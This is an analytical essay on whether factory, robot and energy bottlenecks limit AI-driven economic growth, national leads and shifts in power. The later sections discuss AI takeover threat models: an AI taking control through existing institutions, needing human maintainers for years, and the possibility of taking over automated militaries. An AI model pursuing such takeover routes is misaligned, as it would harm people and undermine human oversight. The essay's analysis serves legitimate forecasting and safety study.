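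Full automation doesn't lead to explosive growth in every model. RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Yearly growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second world, and the median difference was 2.6 points. RAND presents these results as an upper bound on the economic benefits, although they are far below Hanson's.

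### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) study AI that helps to produce goods and AI that helps to produce ideas. They argue that in both cases growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Depending on the assumptions, their model produces anything from ordinary growth with nearly complete automation to growth without limit.

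Suppose every product needs twenty kinds of work in fixed proportions, and machines take over nineteen of them at no cost. If the whole workforce moves to the twentieth, twenty times as many people do it, and output rises 20-fold. Output can't rise further, however capable the machines become, until people get better at the last task or somebody automates it.

Both sides of the argument can cite this result. The last 5% of the work limits the gain even when machine labour is unlimited, but those who think a 20-fold gain is enough can reply that it equals about 150 years of growth at 2% a year. The result doesn't settle the argument because it doesn't include a timescale. Reaching 20-fold in ten years takes average growth of 35% a year, while reaching it in fifty takes only 6%. With present methods, the world would also need about twenty times as many power stations, mines and factories, and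 the time needed to build them could determine which rate is more realistic.

Fixed proportions are a cautious assumption. If products can use somewhat less of the scarce kind of work, a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu gives a higher ceiling:

highest output relative to today = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here f is the share of tasks that machines can't do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If f is 5%, output can rise to at most 20 times its starting level when σ is 0, and 400 times when σ is one half. Both limits assume that workers can change jobs. If they can't, the limit is 20 times when σ is one half, and output doesn't rise at all when σ is 0.

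Moving workers doesn't help if the last 5% is waiting time, such as the time concrete takes to harden. Even then, a ten-year project would take only six months.

The order of events also matters. The next table assumes an elasticity of one half, free machine labour and no job changes. Its last column shows how much output grows in a year when machines take over one more percentage point of the original work.

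| Share of work that machines can't do | Output relative to today | Growth from the next percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 10 | 11% |
| 5% | 20 | 25% |
| 2% | 50 | 100% |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so by this reckoning an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Similarly, Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. He adds that physical work will require advanced robots as well as AI. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

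Erdil and Besiroglu draw the opposite lesson from the same pattern. If machines take over work at a steady pace, growth is slow at first and extremely fast near the end, so slow early growth doesn't rule out explosive growth later. The disagreement is mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Those could well be manual tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu call the difficulty of robotics one of the more convincing reasons to doubt explosive growth.

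In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American history to estimate the pace. They find that the machines doing a task have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the people doing it, so a task starts to improve faster when it passes from people to machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a discussion with them, automation accounts for about half of past growth.

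The resulting forecasts show slow growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives a forecast in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over fourteen years, 4% adds less than 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth.

Jones and Tonetti also consider a scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere", named after the long run of rapid improvement in computer chips. In that scenario, yearly economic growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

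History is a sensible starting point, but it only covers automation done by people. If AI could design and test robots for the remaining tasks, the last weak links might disappear much faster than the earlier ones did. On the other hand, the scenario's name suggests that every kind of machine improves the way chips have. Smelters can't, because their energy use is already fairly close to the thermodynamic minimum.

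The economist Daron Acemoglu has made the lowest well-known estimate. He expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, as Potlogea and Ho report. He multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the share is about 5% and the saving about 15%, which raises productivity by roughly 0.7%. Some extra investment in equipment brings the GDP gain to between 1% and 1.5%.

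The supply of factories and robots hardly matters for a change this small. Acemoglu doesn't model machines that can do every job, so his estimate and Hanson's describe different technologies. His estimate could be right about the AI that firms adopt in the next few years without applying to growth after a superintelligence arrives.

### A robot build-out or slow adoption?

Growth forecasts also don't show when any particular machine will exist. Epoch AI's essay on futurism points out that a hundredfold rise in world GDP wouldn't show whether people had reached other stars or whether AI could build molecular nanotechnology. Two well-known accounts from April 2025 instead describe the steps in words.

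*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional American company's AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where governments waive most regulations and AI does the planning. Displaced workers move there for high pay and follow the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories.

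By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. The zones would double in about a year if they were cut off from the rest of the economy, and trade makes them grow faster. By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. By 2035 they have put trillions of tonnes of material into orbit around the Sun.

The main precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume the switch to robots goes about five times as fast, which they call a reasonable but very uncertain guess. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, while the country's total output rose by only about three quarters. The war is good evidence that one product can multiply quickly when a government diverts materials and workers to it, but much weaker evidence that a whole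 economy can double in a year.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also compare the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant can produce 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh about 1.5 million tonnes. They estimate, by scaling up from the Empire State Building, that the plant weighs less than a million tonnes, so it can make more than its own weight in cars each year. But the comparison leaves out the mines, smelters and suppliers that would also have to double. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite insects and algae as signs that much shorter doubling times may be possible later.

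The weight comparison is more useful for the robots. If each weighs 70 kg, a million a month come to 840,000 tonnes a year, little more than half the weight of the cars the Shanghai plant makes. The amount of metal therefore shouldn't prevent the build-out, but precision gears, motors and hands could, and so could the time needed to find out how the robots fail. The story reaches about 20 million robots roughly two years after superintelligence, while Binder's model takes four years from when robots can do every job.

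Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something much slower. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from adoption by people and organisations. Invention can speed up without the other two keeping pace. When electric motors replaced steam engines, for example, factories took decades to get the full benefit, because owners had to rearrange buildings and reorganise work to suit the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be as important as electricity was, but they expect its effects to take decades to spread too.

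They stress feedback from real use. A company developing driverless cars, for example, has to run them on a small scale, learn from the failures and expand as the cars become safer. Where mistakes can kill, nobody should expect companies to skip steps in this process.

The special economic zones in *AI 2027* amount to a reply, because a new factory has no old layout to rearrange and an AI that manages everyone doesn't have to wait for a company to change its habits. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct answer published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, argues that people are already taking up AI much faster than earlier inventions, even in professions such as medicine. That is good evidence about chatbots, which a doctor can try in a minute, but a hospital that wants robot nurses has to buy them and find out whether they are safe.

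New zones would remove many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but not the need for feedback. A million robots would gather more than 2,700 years of working experience every day, enough to reveal most common faults within weeks. Faults caused by years of wear would take longer to find.

In November 2025, members of both groups wrote a joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger AI exists, and that AI able to do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when such AI will arrive. Revisions to the expected date, such as the AI Futures Project's small one in 2026, don't change how long the factories take.

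### The assumptions side by side

The table gives the elasticity of substitution where a model has one.

| Model | What somebody has to build | Ease of substitution | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Computers and ordinary capital, both available instantly | 1 between labour and capital | 45% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computers and ordinary capital, paid for by saving | 1 between labour and capital | Over 30% a year if digital workers are cheap enough |
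| *GATE* | Chips and ordinary capital, at a higher price if built quickly, but no robots | About 0.6 between tasks, 1 between labour and capital | About 6 to 60% a year during automation |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines that take over one task after another | Below 1 between tasks | Output 4% higher by 2040, or growth of 13% a year by then in the fastest scenario |
| Acemoglu | Little beyond software and some extra equipment | Hardly matters for so small a change | Less than 2% in ten years |
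| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Robots and factories in special zones | No figure | A doubling in about a year by the end of 2028 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Products that work reliably, and organisations that can use them | No figure | Decades |

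## Does a physical bottleneck also slow shifts in power?

Power could shift faster than industry grows, because a government, a company or an AI can gain control of existing factories, which may take much less time than building new ones. Even the robot build-out in *AI 2027* takes years to fill the world with new factories, but a takeoff slowed by physical work could still be too fast to manage.

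### Three speeds

A takeoff involves growth in what AI can do, growth in what industry can produce, and shifts in military, economic or political control. These can happen at different speeds.

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because physical work is harder to automate than mental work. AI research covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, produces plenty of documents that an AI can learn from, and happens entirely on computers. Data about physical work is expensive to collect.

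They also expect industry to grow more slowly at first. A company that has trained a powerful AI can immediately run millions of copies, while the designer of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions. They add that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, compared with a doubling time of perhaps one to four years for robots. This comparison is weaker support, because the range for robots is a rough guess and overlaps with the other figures.

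A transfer of control has no comparable minimum time. At noon on inauguration day, a new American president takes command of the armed forces. This requires soldiers and officials to obey a different person, but it doesn't require anyone to build anything.

Conquest doesn't always require rapid industrial growth either. In 1757 the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, after one of his commanders agreed to stand aside. Eight years later it was collecting the taxes of one of the richest regions in the world, even though Britain's economy was growing by about 1% a year at most. The Company succeeded by working through local soldiers, bankers and officials. This shows how quickly control can shift within existing institutions, but it's only weak evidence that an AI could do the same, because the Company had already been trading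 in India for about 150 years.

### Using what already exists

An AI or its owners could gain influence in ordinary ways, such as earning money, managing other firms' factories or giving advice that governments come to rely on. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to make robots with the machines they already have. If only one company sold such AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several competed, the German firms might keep most of them. Either the AI company or the German firms could therefore gain economic power from the same factories and workers.

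People could also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. In an interview with Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud compares people today with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. That shift took generations and many new factories, so the comparison is more useful for showing how owners can lose power than for estimating how fast.

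Binder fears that full automation could let every government ignore its people, as rulers who live off oil wells already can. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Full automation would have to wait for robots, and until then, somebody who took control quickly would still need a great many people to keep working.

### What people could still withhold

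The main argument that a physical bottleneck does slow shifts in power is that an AI would still need people to keep its infrastructure running. Yudkowsky has written of a takeover in which everyone on Earth suddenly drops dead. An essay from AI Impacts replies that an AI that did this in anything like today's world would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations that supply it. RAND lists the ability to survive without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, The Sociable reports.

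Ajeya Cotra illustrates the same dependence with farming. Tractors and harvesters do most of the work, but without people to operate them, output would fall to zero, just as it would have without people a thousand years ago. The same is true of every other major part of the economy.

People who run power stations have much more immediate leverage over an AI than people who make chips. A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, whereas one without new chips could run for years, gradually losing capacity as equipment failed.

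An AI might also need people's work without needing their consent. The East India Company depended on Indian soldiers for a century before a large part of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and Britain then put down the rebellion. Workers can bargain only if they know what is happening, can act together and can't easily be replaced. An AI that served a government could rely on that government's power to tax, hire and punish.

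In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggests they could ask how many people AI would still need, and whether those people would have to be experts or could simply follow its instructions, as well as when it could do without people altogether. In the stage of AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar describe, almost any healthy adult could do many jobs that now take years to learn. Experts might then lose their leverage well before robots arrived, even though AI still needed many people for physical work.

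### How long would the dependence last?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers self-sufficient AI plausible within 5 to 10 years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Both estimates count from the present and include the time needed to invent good enough machines, so they don't show how long people would keep their leverage once a superintelligence existed.

*AI 2027* reaches 20 million robots in two years, and Binder's model does so in four. If each robot worked day and night and replaced four people, they could replace roughly 80 million workers. That is about a tenth of the 800 million or so people who work in industry worldwide. The hundreds of millions of robots in Binder's model after eight years would be enough to do most or all industrial work.

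An AI would have to replace only some industrial workers, since much of industry makes things it wouldn't need. But the supply chain for chips and electricity depends on mining, chemicals, transport and machine tools, so the share it had to replace might not be small. On these estimates, the AI would depend on people for between two and eight years after robots became capable enough, or much longer if the robot build-out took Lee's ten to twenty years.

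People's leverage would also shrink throughout this period, and they might see little reason to use it at the start, when it would be greatest. Cotra describes a much later stage when every country relies entirely on an automated military, and says AI systems could then take over trivially if they wanted to.

### How much is a lead worth?

The same growth rates affect rivalry between countries. If two economies start at the same size and grow in the same way, but one starts earlier, the leader's advantage is:

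production ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

Binder gives the example of a two-year lead with output doubling every year, which means the leader produces four times as much as its rival. The table adds slower and faster growth. It also includes a seven-month lead, because the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* put American AI firms that far ahead of Chinese ones.

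| Doubling time | Seven-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 times the production | 16 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5 years | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 35 years (growth of 2% a year) | 1.01 | 1.04 |

If production doubles every five years, a two-year lead gives a country only about a third more production, which a larger country could easily outweigh. A country could also be first to a superintelligence but slow to build robots, so a lead in AI models isn't necessarily a lead in industry.

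The fourfold advantage would also take time to appear. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. After about six years, the leader's supply would have quadrupled and that of a rival two years behind would have doubled, so the leader would have twice as much. The advantage would reach fourfold only once both were doubling every year.

Binder argues that military power still depends on industry, and that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every weapon without needing workers. A fourfold economic advantage, though very large, might not bring a quick victory. In 1941 the American economy was roughly five times the size of Japan's, and the war between them lasted nearly four years, though the United States was also fighting Germany. Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between economic size and military power. North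 Korea's economy is around a thousandth the size of the American one, yet its warheads make attacking it extremely dangerous.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence would itself give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that every month of lead matters. If production doubles every year, a one-month lead yields only 6% more production. A lead that short could be decisive only if the AI made existing forces far more effective, and we can't tell from production figures whether it would.

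### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Under steady exponential growth, a leader that is four times as large stays four times as large. Davidson's Forethought post considers what would happen if growth kept accelerating because larger economies grew faster. He uses this equation:

output = starting output / (1 − k × starting output × time)

Here k sets the overall pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and neither trades nor shares technology with the rest of the world. Its share rises to 86% by the time it has grown tenfold, and to 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only the period before land, energy or something else runs short.

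A country with less than half of world output couldn't do this alone, because the others could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. If output doubled every year and all other countries stayed two years behind, its share would rise to 57%. With doubling every five years, the same lead would raise it to only 31%. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

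No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly. Davidson imagines that output everywhere might fall by two thirds. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about nineteen months. He thinks a government might accept that loss to gain lasting dominance, or cut trade gradually to avoid it.

Davidson is more worried by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Rivals can take apart a robot they have bought or learn from an AI they can use, and firms in the leading country would want to sell to them. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal China's most advanced AI in case China takes the lead. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become rare once AIs do all the sensitive work, because no human would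 know the secrets. That seems plausible for software, but rivals could still learn from examining a robot. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

Davidson and MacAskill returned to the question in the January 2026 Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* Its summary raises the possibility that authoritarian governments lose the race to advanced AI but win the race to industrial dominance.

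The summary also suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a thirty-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The thirty years probably reflect how long economies have recently taken to double. But an economy can also double by building more of the same factories, as in Binder's main calculation. It would then have more weapons, but they wouldn't be thirty years more advanced. Twice the GDP implies such a lead only if the extra output comes from better technology or pays for it.

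A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A leader would therefore run into limits on Earth while others caught up, but it could keep growing in space. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the unclaimed resources. Forethought's *ForeWord* describes a discussion of whether the United States could offset a Chinese lead in industry on Earth with its launch capacity, which might be around 99% of the world's total once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying.

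Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it bought $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before rivals caught up with its AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else has. If it doubled every year, it would be worth only $1.7 trillion. Davidson bet against monthly doubling right after human-level AI arrives, but later added that it was more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

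### Which takeoff arguments hold up?

Suppose all the engineering constraints hold, molecular nanotechnology offers no shortcut, and even fully automated industry takes about a year to double. Three forecasts then lose most of their support: that near-light-speed spacecraft will arrive within a year or two of capable AI, that a superintelligence could do without people almost immediately, and that a company could outgrow the world in nine months. All three rely on a physical step taking only weeks or months.

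A physical bottleneck does much less to weaken the argument for a software intelligence explosion, though that argument could still fail if research ran short of computing power. The case for rapid industrial growth also holds up, but the growth would take place over years. A lead of a year or two would still matter at that pace, but it would matter far less if industry took five years to double.

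Some argue that AI or its owners could gain control through existing companies and governments, which wouldn't require new factories. Whether this would work depends on how persuasive and useful the AI is, how much people entrust to it, and how well they can resist. Engineering constraints therefore don't justify concluding that a takeoff would be slow enough to manage. But they do make it likely that whoever gained control would need the work of millions of people for several years afterwards.
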